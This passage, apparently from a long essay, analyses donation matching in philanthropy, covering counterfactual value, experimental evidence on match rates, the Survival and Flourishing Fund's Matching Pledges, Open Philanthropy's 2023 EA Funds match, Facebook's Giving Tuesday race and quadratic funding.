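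The exception is a donor who disagrees with the pledger about what is valuable. If the pledger would otherwise fund global health, a matched gift to AI safety is worth nearly double to a donor who thinks only AI safety matters, but nothing extra to one who values the two causes equally. Kaufman's rule of thumb is to take a match seriously only when the funder will match gifts to any charity, as some employers do, because a donor can then redirect money that would probably have gone somewhere much less useful.

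### Two people taking credit for the same money

In 2016 effective altruists began to debate another objection, which applies even if the pledger would not otherwise have donated the money. Alice offers to match one dollar, and Bob gives a dollar because of her offer. Each believes they caused the charity to receive $2, so together they claim credit for $4, although the charity received only $2. Howard (2024) asked other effective altruists about matching in *Is donation-matching deceptive?*, and Habryka replied with this argument and said that matching campaigns tend to be dishonest.

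Two donors in a match can both truthfully claim credit for the same money if neither would have given without the other. If Alice and Bob would otherwise have bought ice cream, the match has brought the charity two dollars that it would not have had. Double-counting becomes a problem when both donors have already set the money aside for charity. Suppose Carl and Denise have a dollar each, charity A does 3 units of good per dollar, and charity B does 2. Without a match, they both give to A, which produces 6 units. Charity B then persuades Carl to offer a match. He expects his dollar to bring B two dollars, or 4 units, which is more than the 3 he could get at A. Denise reasons the same way, so they both switch to B and the total falls to 4.

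Denise could have avoided this by asking where Carl's dollar would go if she ignored his offer. If it would go to A, then *a* is 1.5 relative to a dollar given to B, and her own dollar at B is worth 1 + (1 − 1.5) = 0.5. That is one unit of good, compared with 3 if she gives to A. Many donors to AI safety groups are in a similar position, because they decide how much to give each year before comparing charities.

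### From GiveWell's own matches to FarmKind

GiveWell tried matching after all in 2019, for new donors who had heard its podcast advertisements. Four donors put up $250,000, and 740 new donors claimed all of it. The next year GiveWell announced that it would run more matches. To keep them genuine, it would compare each pledge with the pledger's past gifts and likely giving that year, tell pledgers that it wanted only money they would not otherwise have donated, and return anything that other donors didn't claim. One of its 2020 offers covered only first-time donors, up to $250 each, according to the terms on its website. GiveWell expected pledges to become harder to check, because once matches are regular, donors may hold back ordinary gifts until they are asked to pledge.

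A reader replied that even a true match brings no real benefit if the pledger would otherwise have supported an equally good charity. GiveWell agreed with the general point but said that it is hard to find out what the pledger would otherwise have done, even by asking them. Another reader suggested putting the pledged money in a third party's account and sending it to a worse charity if nobody claimed it. Kaufman, in *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), thought that GiveWell was essentially taking the pledgers' word. He suggested turning down a fraction of the pledges and seeing whether the money went to anything similarly good. If GiveWell chose which pledges to refuse at random, it would have a small randomised trial of *a*.

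The argument returned in 2024 over FarmKind, a donation platform that aims to help farmed animals. Its users split a gift between their favourite charity and one that FarmKind recommends, and FarmKind adds a bonus to both. In *FarmKind's Illusory Offer* (2024), Kaufman takes the example of a $150 gift with a $30 bonus. FarmKind shows each charity getting $75 from the donor and $15 from the bonus fund. But the $30 was going to effective animal charities anyway, so Kaufman thinks it clearer to say that the donor gave $90 to the favourite and $60 to the recommended charity, which also got the whole bonus. A donor who cared only about the favourite could have given it more by sending it the full $150 directly.

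FarmKind's founders replied that money from the fund does reach the favourite charity and that they explain the system openly. They added that much of the fund came from people who would not otherwise have given to animal charities, such as relatives who contributed to a friend's birthday fundraiser. They also argued that donors who use up the bonuses make it easier to ask for more, much as buying a chicken leads a shop to order another. This last argument is their strongest, because it gives a reason to think a donation has some further effect even when the money in the fund is already committed. But the effect is indirect and hard to measure, and a donor who sees a bonus on a screen is unlikely to have it in mind. The founders conceded that they should avoid attaching specific numbers to claims about multiplied impact.

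Giving Multiplier, the older platform that inspired FarmKind, responded to similar criticism in 2021 by adding an explanatory page, *Transparency in Donation Matching*. On it, Giving Multiplier advises people not to use the site if they only want to support their favourite charity, or if they would have given the full sum to a highly effective one anyway.

Some people with fundraising experience think the critics exaggerate how often the pledger would have given the full sum anyway. One participant in the FarmKind dispute had worked at three or four non-profits that ran matches, and only once had the charity expected the full sum regardless of what other donors did. Charities also propose matches to persuade the pledger, who may give more because a challenge is exciting. In that case the match does bring in new money, but not necessarily because small donors responded to it.

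Others defend matching because it raises more money. GiveDirectly's *Our experiments to raise more money for people in poverty* (2024) says the charity will keep offering matches because its recipients benefit, though it acknowledges in a footnote that a fully counterfactual match is rarely feasible. A defender of this policy argued that many people give on impulse, so if scrupulous charities alone gave up matching, unscrupulous ones would get those donations. The reply was that charities shouldn't deceive donors who think carefully. That reply is stronger for AI safety groups, whose supporters often read long budgets and argue about them in the comments.

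Kaufman himself doesn't object to taking part in other people's matches. *Participating in Donation Matching* treats a match as a way of telling friends that a cause is worth supporting and asking them to join in, provided that the pledger answers honestly if anyone asks where the money would otherwise go. A participant in Howard's discussion proposed testing any claim in an appeal by asking whether donors would feel deceived if they read up on it after giving. He didn't think matching would make him feel that way, though Habryka's objections suggest that other donors might. An organisation could avoid most of the problem by adding a sentence to the appeal saying what will happen to unclaimed money.

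### Do matches raise more money?

The best-known test of donation matching is Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). In August 2005, a liberal American non-profit that campaigns on civil liberties wrote to 50,083 past donors, everyone it could still contact except those who had given more than $1,000. A third of them, chosen at random, got the ordinary letter. The others were also told that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar they gave. Karlan and List also varied the cap on the match and the size of the example gift, but neither made much difference.

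| Letter | Share who gave | Raised per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| Rate of 1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| Rate of 2 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| Rate of 3 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Together, the matching letters raised 19% more per letter than the ordinary one because more people gave, though the average gift was slightly smaller. The gain in money is less certain than the gain in donors. Given the standard errors, it could be anything from about zero to 31 cents a letter. Karlan and List found that the match raised giving by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush but made hardly any difference in states that had voted for John Kerry.

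The people who received matching letters gave $32,300. At the rate of the ordinary letters they would have given about $27,200, so the match brought in roughly $5,100. Under its terms the pledgers owed about $64,600, so each matching dollar produced about eight cents of new giving. That is a small gain for a pledger who would have given to the charity anyway, but too little to justify moving money from a better charity in the hope of doubling its effect.

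A higher rate didn't help much, if at all. GiveDirectly came to the same conclusion from its own email tests, which compared matching rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 with no match. (GiveDirectly counts the donor's own dollar, so it calls a rate of 1 "2x".) People who got any of the three offers were three to five times as likely to donate as those offered no match, with no significant difference between the rates. That effect is far larger than Karlan and List's, and GiveDirectly doesn't publish the number of people in the test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. At a rate of 0.1, GiveDirectly raised 40% less than at a rate of 1, but it used 94% less matching money. It now mostly offers 0.5.

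GiveDirectly also tried an all-or-nothing offer on its monthly donors. It told some that if they increased their monthly gift, a match would double the first month. It told others that a donor would give $25,000 if 50 people increased their monthly gifts within five days. The second offer led 2.6% of people to give more, compared with 0.7% for the first, and raised 2.3 times as much. But only 34 people responded, so GiveDirectly didn't receive the $25,000.

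Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, combined 137 estimates from 26 papers on matches and on rebates, which return part of a gift to the donor. At a matching rate of *m*, a donor can deliver a dollar to a charity for 1/(1 + *m*) dollars, so a rate of 1 cuts the price to 50 cents. For matches, they report an average elasticity of −2.44, which means that when the price falls by 1%, the charity receives about 2.4% more, including the matching money. Where a paper reported no elasticity, they divided the proportional change in donations by the proportional change in price. By that method, a match at a rate of 1 would have an elasticity of −2 even if donors gave no more than before, because the charity's receipts double when the price halves.

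The donor's own gift is a better guide to whether a match persuades anyone. On that measure, the estimates for matches average −0.63, which means donors give about 30% more at a matching rate of 1. The effect on a real campaign is probably smaller, because Clochard and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias, and because participants in more than half of the studies were giving away money that the experimenters had just handed them.

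### New money or moved money

Part of a match's effect may come from who funds it rather than from the lower price of giving. J-PAL, a research network, describes a trial in which 52,988 past donors to the anti-poverty group TechnoServe got letters announcing a match of two dollars for every dollar given. The share of people who gave was 0.23 percentage points higher when the letter named the Gates Foundation as the match's funder than when the funder was anonymous. Donors seem to have taken the foundation's name as evidence that TechnoServe was good.

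If a match works partly as a recommendation, an unconditional gift might work too. List and Daniel Rondeau tested this with 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Karlan and List report that seed money did well and a one-to-one match did less well, though the sample was too small to be sure. Instead of a match, Kaufman suggests making the gift outright and then challenging others to follow. On this evidence, an organisation might lose little by doing so, and it would have no condition to explain.

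Matches may also persuade some groups and not others. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found that current donors tended to respond to a match, while lapsed donors didn't respond or gave less. In the 2005 letters, the match worked better on people whose past gifts were below $35. *Intuitive Donating* (Horn and Karlan, 2018) found that matches increased giving among shoppers at an online auction site who were asked for a dollar at the checkout. MIRI's donors in the summer of 2015 gave about $2,400 each on average, so none of these results transfers easily to them.

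It is much less clear whether a match raises more over several years. Karlan and List counted gifts for one month after the letter, and the charity asks its donors for money eight to ten times a year, so some people may have given in August instead of October. In Stephan Meier's experiment with students in Zurich, which Karlan and List also describe, more students gave when he offered to add 50% to their gifts, but over the longer run, students who had received a match gave less than those who hadn't. Someone who worked at a public radio station told GiveWell that some listeners wait for a match before they donate. On Giving Tuesday in 2022, donations to GiveDirectly came in half as fast once its $150,000 of matching money had run out, though the time of day may partly explain the drop.

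Researchers know even less about whether matches take money from other charities. Epperson and Reif (2017), in *Matching Schemes and Public Goods*, concluded from earlier experiments that a match usually increases what a charity receives without reducing what donors give themselves. They listed long-term effects and competition between causes as subjects for future research. Competition matters a lot in AI safety, where a few hundred people read the same forums and choose among the same organisations each winter. If a match persuades one of them to send MIRI $5,000 that would have gone to another safety group, the gift raises MIRI's total without raising the field's.

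## Matches paid by the field's own large funders

In 2025 SFF began to pay part of its grants through Matching Pledges, which pay out only in proportion to what the recipient raises from others. Open Philanthropy had tried something similar in 2023 with two funds that effective altruists give to. Both funders wanted the recipients to depend on them less and were willing to let other donors influence how much the funders paid.

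### How a Matching Pledge works

Applicants design their own match, under rules set out in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. Each applicant who wants a pledge chooses:

- a matching rate, from 0.25x to 4x;
- a baseline, *S*, which is the amount it would like as an ordinary grant before any of the money becomes conditional;
- the sum of outside donations, *D*, that it wants SFF to match;
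- a deadline, which in the 2025 round could be 31 December or the end of March, June or September 2026;
- any donors whose gifts should not count.

A group funded every year by one large donor might exclude that donor from the match, so that it has to find new supporters to claim the money.

The largest possible pledge, *M*, is the matching rate multiplied by *D*. If SFF recommends *R* dollars in total, the first *S* dollars come as an ordinary grant, the next *M* as a pledge, and anything above *S* + *M* as an ordinary grant again. When *R* is more than *S*, therefore,

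pledge = the smaller of *M* and *R* − *S*.

Suppose a small policy group asks for a baseline of $80,000 and a rate of 0.5x, and thinks it can raise $300,000 from other donors. Its largest possible pledge is $150,000.

| SFF recommends | Ordinary grant | Pledge | Outside gifts needed to claim it all | Group's total if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $60,000 | None | None | $60,000 |
| $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | $440,000 |
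| $400,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |

A group recommended for $200,000 has to earn 60% of SFF's money by fundraising, while one recommended for $400,000 has to earn less than 40%, because everything above $230,000 is unconditional.

At the end of each quarter, the group can email SFF copies of the acknowledgements it sent to donors. SFF checks them, and the funder then pays the matching money for that quarter. The group can claim part of a pledge without raising enough to claim all of it, but each quarterly claim must be for at least $10,000 in matching money, which requires $20,000 in donations at a 0.5x match.

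This minimum matters for small pledges. Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, had a pledge of $26,000 at 1x and told donors that it needed to raise at least $10,000 to get any of it. Donors may also have to help show that their gifts are eligible. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers work on safety projects, had $50,000 of matching money left when it appealed on the crowdfunding site Manifund. It asked donors to email a receipt and give SFF permission to contact them to confirm that the gift was eligible. A gift without this email still helps the camp but may not be matched.

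SFF says the pledges aren't binding. The funder has to approve each payment, and SFF warns that some might not happen if problems come up. Palisade Research (2025), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, told its own donors a little more firmly that its match "will double every donation up to $1,133,000".

### The leverage multiplier

Asking for a pledge can increase the amount that SFF recommends. SFF reasons that $100,000 which attracts another $100,000 does more good than $100,000 alone, so its software gives extra weight to applicants who accept a match:

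1. The software divides up the money as if nobody had asked for a match.
2. It calculates the value of each organisation's share, using the evaluators' figures for how much good each further dollar would do.
3. It calculates the expected value again with outside donations included. The result depends on the matching rate, the baseline and how much of the pledge the organisation will probably claim.
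4. It divides the value with outside donations by the value without them. SFF calls the answer the organisation's "leverage multiplier". It is 1 for an organisation without a pledge.
5. It multiplies the evaluators' figures for that organisation by the multiplier, then divides up the money again.

This simplified example uses invented numbers. One evaluator has $200,000 to divide between two organisations, Ash and Birch, in blocks of $50,000. The evaluator thinks Ash could use at most five blocks, and values each block as follows.

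| Block | Value at Ash | Value at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 10 | 11 |
| Second | 8 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |
| Fifth | 2 | 3 |

Without matching, the four best blocks are worth 11, 10, 9 and 8, so each organisation gets $100,000. Ash's share is worth 10 + 8 = 18.

Now suppose that Ash has asked for all its money as a pledge at 1x, and the evaluator expects it to claim the full amount. Outside donors then add $100,000, which pays for Ash's third and fourth blocks and brings the value to 28. The multiplier is 28/18, or about 1.56, so Ash's blocks now count as 15.6, 12.4, 9.3 and so on. The four best blocks are Ash's first three and Birch's first, because Birch's second block, at 9, is slightly below Ash's third. SFF would recommend $150,000 for Ash and $50,000 for Birch.

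At a rate of 4x, Ash would need only $25,000 from outside to claim $100,000. The outside money is worth 3 more units, so the multiplier is 21/18, or about 1.17, and each organisation still gets $100,000. At 0.25x, Ash would need $400,000, but the evaluator sees little use for most of it. The multiplier rises only to 30/18, or about 1.67, and Ash still gets three blocks. Ash would have to raise four times as much per dollar of SFF's money as at 1x, without getting a larger recommendation.

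The multiplier also depends on how much of the pledge the evaluator expects the organisation to claim. If the evaluator thought Ash would claim only half of a $100,000 pledge at 1x, Ash would end up with $50,000 from SFF and $50,000 from other donors. An ordinary grant would have given it the same $100,000, so its multiplier would be 1. An organisation with loyal donors can therefore gain more from this system than a new, little-known one.

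Birch lost $50,000 in this example without asking for anything. In practice, an applicant like Birch need not lose, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget isn't fixed. The fund estimated that its main 2024 round would distribute $5 million to $15 million, and the final figure was $19.86 million. Tallinn could respond to Ash's higher score by spending more and leave Birch's grant unchanged.

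### Gifts that would have come anyway

SFF's rules don't require the pledge to cause the outside donations, though the multiplier makes most sense if it does. A gift counts if the organisation receives the money after SFF announces the pledge and before the deadline, even if the donor promised it months earlier or has never heard of the match. Gifts can come from individuals, foundations or companies. The only exclusions are SFF's own money, money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's funders, and gifts from donors whom the applicant has excluded.

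This gives applicants a reason to delay gifts, because money counts in full towards the match if it arrives after the announcement and not at all if it arrives before. If a foundation promises a group $500,000 while SFF is still considering the group's application, the group benefits from asking the foundation to wait.

It can also make the multiplier raise an organisation's weight when the weight should fall. Suppose donors were going to give Ash $100,000 whatever SFF did. Those gifts would pay for Ash's first two blocks, so SFF's $100,000 would pay for the third and fourth, which are worth 10 units instead of 18. Ash should then get less weight than it had before matching was proposed, but the software would give it 56% more.

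Evaluators could correct for this by lowering their figures for applicants who are likely to get money elsewhere. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of the evaluators, says they pay too little attention to applicants' runway and to whether a grant would replace money from Good Ventures or other funders, partly because the software doesn't draw attention to either. It adds that some evaluators didn't know how to express their views in the software, especially about Matching Pledges. This is one insider's opinion, but if it is right, the multiplier is based on poor figures.

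SFF has some excuse for the loose rule. Donors' motives would be hard to check, and donors would soon learn which answer qualified for the match. SFF also wants to defer somewhat to other donors about how much an organisation should receive. A gift that a foundation planned before the match existed is good evidence that the foundation rates the organisation highly, perhaps better evidence than a gift that the match attracted. But it is no evidence that SFF's pledge brought in new money. SFF uses one definition of an eligible gift both to defer to other donors and to attract new money, and the definition suits the first purpose much better.

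### The pledges of 2025

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 29 Matching Pledges worth $8.83 million, about a quarter of the round. The table shows the eight largest and how much each organisation would need to raise in donations to claim its full pledge.

| Organisation | Pledge | Rate | Outside gifts needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1x | $1.39M | 31 December 2025 |
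| PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation | $994,000 | 1x | $0.99M | 30 June 2026 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | 1x | $0.93M | 31 March 2026 |
| FAR.AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2.88M | 30 September 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2.78M | 30 September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | $500,000 | 1x | $0.50M | 30 June 2026 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | 0.25x | $2.00M | 31 March 2026 |
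| METR, which tests what AI models can do | $428,000 | 1x | $0.43M | 30 September 2026 |

Some organisations advertised larger matches than these because they included Speculation Grants, the quick early awards that SFF often makes while an application waits for the main round. In 2025, SFF also made $0.88 million of these grants conditional on outside donations. Palisade's $1,133,000 match combined its pledge with a $205,000 Speculation Grant. MIRI's pledge and its $215,000 Speculation Grant totalled $1,607,000, which its appeal rounded to "$1.6 million".

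Twenty-two of the 29 organisations chose a rate of 1x, which SFF suggests as the default. Claiming all 29 pledges would take about $15.4 million in outside gifts. Four organisations that chose 0.25x (the three in the table and the Effective Institutions Project) would need $9.1 million of that. At the other extreme, the Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x and could claim its $270,000 by raising $90,000.

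A low matching rate is less of an obstacle for an organisation that expects large grants. FAR.AI secured $30 million in 2025. If eligible funders gave it a tenth of that amount between the announcement and the deadline, it could claim its whole pledge without raising anything from the public. A small donation to such an organisation therefore probably releases no matching money.

Lightcone relied more on the public, and the 0.25x rate made its full match harder to claim. If its eligible gifts totalled only the $1.46 million shown on Every.org's counter by June 2026, it could claim at most $364,000 of its $500,000, and less if some of those gifts arrived after March. Its donors were more likely than FAR.AI's to release matching money, but only 25 cents for each dollar they gave.

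The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the programme and its goals for 2026 and added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applicants to these rounds fill in the same main form, so they can apparently ask for pledges too. Matches of this kind may therefore spread to charities unrelated to AI.

Tallinn has also offered a match to other large funders. In *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, Yang (2026) reported in October that Tallinn will put at least $5 million into a prize for independent organisations that get leading AI laboratories to help inspect each other's safety before they deploy new systems. He will add 50 cents for every dollar other funders give, up to another $5 million. If they give the $10 million needed for the full match, the prize would reach $20 million.

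### Whether MIRI's match was real

MIRI (2025) told donors that it would receive SFF's money only if donations matched it. A reader asked why SFF would impose this condition, which seemed a strange way to do as much good as possible. Tallinn replied that it was an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested", and that applicants were free to ignore the option. Mowshowitz (2025), an evaluator, describes the same pressure in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were many good ones, a lot of them from organisations that were outgrowing what SFF could support.

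Somebody who worked part-time for SFF told other readers that any money MIRI's donors didn't claim would go back to Tallinn, and in that sense the match was "pretty counterfactual". They guessed that SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant, but they expected the difference to grow in later rounds because SFF wants to reward applicants who ask for a match.

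For a donor in December 2025, the pledge already existed, and MIRI would lose any part of it that went unclaimed. That loss mattered less if Tallinn would soon give the returned money to a similar group. The SFF worker said that the size of a round depends partly on how good the applications and the evaluators' analysis are. If Tallinn funds everything he thinks is good enough, getting $1,000 back from MIRI's pledge may not lead him to give another $1,000 to anyone soon. The match would then be more valuable than if SFF had a fixed budget.

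When it applied, MIRI faced a different choice, between an outright grant and a matching pledge. Suppose SFF would have given it $1.4 million outright (an invented figure, to fit "not a lot less"). By asking for a $1.6 million pledge instead, MIRI gave up a certain $1.4 million. If the match attracted no new donations, the pledge would be worth more than the grant only if MIRI could expect to claim more than 87.5% of it. If MIRI claimed all of it, SFF would contribute $200,000 more than it would have outright, far less than the $1.6 million in the appeal. Most of the match's potential benefit to MIRI therefore depended on whether it persuaded people to give more, which nobody has measured.

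The SFF worker also thought that a poor public response would make SFF somewhat less enthusiastic about MIRI in future. A donation might therefore help MIRI get later grants, even if it released no money from this one.

During the campaign, one reader thought it was a good time to give because MIRI didn't seem close to $1.6 million. The reasoning was sound, since a gift releases extra matching money only if the other donors would leave part of the match unclaimed. Donors filled the match in a late rush, so most gifts released no extra money, but the donors couldn't have known that when they gave.

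A donor who wants to release matching money should therefore prefer a campaign that seems likely to fall short. Donors who follow Bensinger's instinct to help campaigns that are nearly at their goal will be giving to the matches that other people are most likely to fill.

### Open Philanthropy's match in 2023

EA Funds collects donations, which appointed managers distribute as grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund supports work on existential risk and the far future, and its Infrastructure Fund supports projects that build the effective altruism community. By 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying a substantial part of both funds' budgets and all of EA Funds' operating costs. Both funds' chairs also worked at Open Philanthropy. After the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, collapsed, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both wanted EA Funds to be more clearly independent.

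The chairs agreed to step down from the funds, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year across the two funds, or who seemed to spend more than $20 million a year on effective altruist and existential-risk causes. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that matching such donors might make the funds more dependent on the existing large funders. SFF's rules have no comparable limit, so Tallinn's money can match a grant from Coefficient Giving.

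Zabel also warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. It was meant to give more influence to people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and liked them. She said the money would otherwise probably go to other longtermist grantmaking projects at Open Philanthropy. If a donor thought those projects would do 90% as much good per dollar as the Long-Term Future Fund, a matched donation was worth 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.2 times an ordinary one, rather than the three times implied by the advertised rate.

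The Long-Term Future Fund wanted $1 million a month for projects that it thought deserved support. It expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $360,000, and calculated that another $1.27 million in donations over the six months would close the gap. This calculation overlooked the $3.5 million cap on Open Philanthropy's contribution. With the cap, the fund needed $2.5 million from donors to reach $6 million, about $1.8 million more than it expected them to give.

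By 21 December 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had used all $3.5 million of its matching money, and EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer match donations to it. The Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million, and EA Funds did not expect it to claim the rest by the end-of-January deadline. EA Funds suggested that donors who liked the two funds about equally, and thought either would use money better than Open Philanthropy, might give to the Infrastructure Fund, whose match was still open.

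At a 2x match rate, these figures imply donations of at least $1.75 million to the Long-Term Future Fund and about $650,000 to the Infrastructure Fund in roughly four months. Both funds did much better than their forecasts for the same period, which come to about $480,000 and $270,000. This is weak evidence of the match's effect, because the forecasts came from a slow period and the funds were also appealing to donors more actively than before. The difference between the funds is more informative, since both had the same match. Donors clearly preferred the Long-Term Future Fund, and by December their choices had sent it $2.2 million more of Open Philanthropy's money than the Infrastructure Fund, so the match was serving its purpose of letting other people's opinions count.

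Readers generally welcomed the attempt to make EA Funds more independent, but some questioned the details. One wanted Open Philanthropy to keep matching after six months and thought 0.5x would be enough. The experiments by Karlan and List and by GiveDirectly offer some support for the lower rate, since higher rates did little to increase giving. Another reader asked who would now pay the operating costs, which were about $700,000 a year. EA Funds wasn't sure, but it might raise the money separately, charge the individual funds or ask a few private donors.

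A small-scale organiser objected that effective altruist donors are a fairly limited group, and that many of the donations the funds hoped to attract might otherwise go to other important causes. The organiser wanted EA Funds to put as much effort into getting more from each dollar as into raising more money. The head of EA Funds replied that it already spent roughly a hundred times as long evaluating and comparing grants as fundraising, and should probably do more fundraising. The reply did not address the concern that the match would move money between good causes.

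The high rate was also hard to reconcile with the aim of independence. Under a 2x match, the matching funder supplies two-thirds of the combined money. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, got $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy for its first $1.75 million from other donors. At 0.25x, the rate that FAR.AI and Lightcone chose, SFF supplies a fifth.

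## Matching money from outside the field

The SFF match that MIRI's donors claimed in 2025 used money that Tallinn might otherwise have given to another AI safety group. A match adds more to the field if the money would otherwise have gone to an unrelated cause or to no charity at all. Four matches in MIRI's 2018 campaign seemed to meet this condition, and together they supplied about 37% of the campaign's total, or roughly $350,000.

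| Source of the match | Charities it could go to | Matching money for MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Double Up Drive, run by poker players | Ten at first, later twelve | $229,000 |
| Donors' employers | Depends on the employer | Over $62,000 |
| Facebook and PayPal | Nearly any US charity | $40,072 |
| WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company | Eighteen that took part | Roughly $15,000–$20,000 |

The first three figures come from MIRI. The WeTrust figure is an estimate based on subtracting the other three from the 37% and on the value of the cryptocurrency MIRI received.

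### Facebook's Giving Tuesday match

On Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after American Thanksgiving, thousands of charities ask for donations. From 2016, Facebook matched gifts that people made through its site that day, dollar for dollar and first come, first served. The matching pool was $2 million in 2017, when the Gates Foundation helped fund it, and $7 million in 2018 and 2019.

A group of effective altruists noticed the match less than a week before the 2017 event and organised donors on a shared spreadsheet. They urged people to give as soon as possible after the match opened, but the pool ran out in 86 seconds, much faster than most of them had expected. Avi Norowitz estimated in a retrospective that only 13% of the group's donations were matched. The organisers continued as EA Giving Tuesday and in later years told donors to aim to give in the first few seconds.

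| Year | Pool lasted | Matched, all EA Giving Tuesday donors | Matched, MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 86 seconds | $48,000 of $379,000 | $11,372 of $48,422 |
| 2018 | About 16 seconds | $469,000 of $719,000 | $40,072 of $61,023 |
| 2019 | 14 seconds | $563,000 of $1.1 million | $45,915 of $77,325 |

In 2018 Facebook offered to match up to $250,000 per charity and $20,000 per donor, but limited each gift to about $2,500. Someone who wanted to give the full $20,000 therefore had to make eight gifts in sixteen seconds. In 2019 the limit per charity fell to $100,000, and MIRI's donors won a little under half of that.

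MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) advised donors to test their cards with small gifts beforehand, synchronise a clock, and fill in the donation form so that only one click remained at 5 a.m. Pacific time. It advised larger donors to open a browser tab for each gift. The year before, one supporter had made eight gifts within 21 seconds, and Facebook had matched five of them. MIRI also explained how to get permission for gifts of up to $9,999, but about half an hour before the start Facebook cut the limit back to $2,499, and large donors had to change their plans. Even so, MIRI raised a fifth of that year's campaign total, counting the match, in one minute.

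The $7 million would almost certainly have gone to charity anyway. People gave more than $125 million on Facebook that day in 2018, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2018), so other donors would have claimed the match moments later. The fast donors changed which charities got it. Kaufman distrusts most matches but made an exception for this one in *Facebook Donation Match* (2018). He described it as distributing money roughly in proportion to how organised a charity's donors are, and thought effective altruists could be very good at organising.

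A donor who thought the average charity did almost no good compared with MIRI could therefore treat a matched dollar as worth nearly two. But the extra money would otherwise have gone to other charities, whose supporters presumably thought well of them too. If every charity had coached its donors equally well, a lot of people would have got up before dawn to donate, and the charities would have divided the $7 million much as before.

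That objection is fair as a criticism of the race as a way of distributing money, but weaker as a criticism of the people who entered, since the rules were public and somebody was going to win. Facebook evidently didn't mind, because it featured the effort in a white paper on Giving Tuesday. Entering also took little time for the sums involved. The organisers spent about 330 hours on the 2018 event, which brought in about $1,400 of matching money per hour, not counting the time of the 209 or so people who gave in the first ten minutes.

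The match may also have brought in some new donations. In a survey after the 2018 event, donors said they would not otherwise have given 12% of the money, about $85,000, in that year or the next. People are poor judges of what they would have done, and the organisers considered the figure highly uncertain. There was also a risk that donors would choose a less effective charity because it was easier to get a match for it. The organisers warned in 2017 that some organisations might be four times as effective as others. A one-to-one match doubles a gift, so a donor who switched to a charity a quarter as effective would do half as much good as with an unmatched gift to the better one.

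Facebook's matching became less generous from 2020, when it matched only the first $2 million in full and added 10% to later gifts. The full match lasted about two seconds, and effective altruists got $412,000 in matching money on donations of $1.6 million. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped matching one-off gifts. Dalton Smith (2022) announced in *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season* that the company would instead match new monthly donors once, after their second payment, up to $100. A donor who had given $200 could then bring a charity $100 in matching money, down from the $20,000 once available to a donor who clicked quickly enough.

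phgubbins, Giving What We Can and Lewars (2023), in *EA Giving Tuesday Hibernation*, gave this as a reason to close the project. They added that the new match seemed to work more like a lottery than a race, which left little for organisers to coordinate. The project was still closed in November 2023.

### WeTrust and quadratic funding

WeTrust, which ran a site for cryptocurrency donations, offered in October 2018 to match gifts of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, up to $100,000 (Crowdfund Insider, *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday*, 2018). By late November MIRI (2018) put the pool at 500 ether, then worth about $53,000. The sum was small, but WeTrust was the first to divide a matching pool by the rule now usually called quadratic funding.

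Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the rule as an answer to free-riding. Suppose each extra dollar for a project would benefit a thousand people by one cent each. The dollar does $10 worth of good, but none of the thousand would give it for a return of one cent. Under the proposed rule, a project that receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets

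total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²,

and a sponsor pays the difference between this and the gifts themselves. Here is what the rule does with $100:

| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total funding | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100 | 10 | $100 | Nothing |
| Four of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| A hundred of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The squares and roots are there to bring funding to the point where more would stop being worthwhile to the donors as a group. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the donations, a donor who has given *c* and adds a little more raises total funding by *S*/√*c* for each extra dollar. A self-interested donor keeps giving until that extra funding is worth a dollar to them, which happens when their own benefit per dollar of funding equals √*c*/*S*. These fractions add up to 1 across all the donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth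 a dollar to the group.

This result requires a sponsor who will pay whatever amount the formula gives. A sponsor with a fixed pool can instead divide it in proportion to those amounts. If the four donors who each gave $25 and the hundred who each gave $1 supported rival projects, and the pool was $1,000, the first project would get $29 and the second $971.

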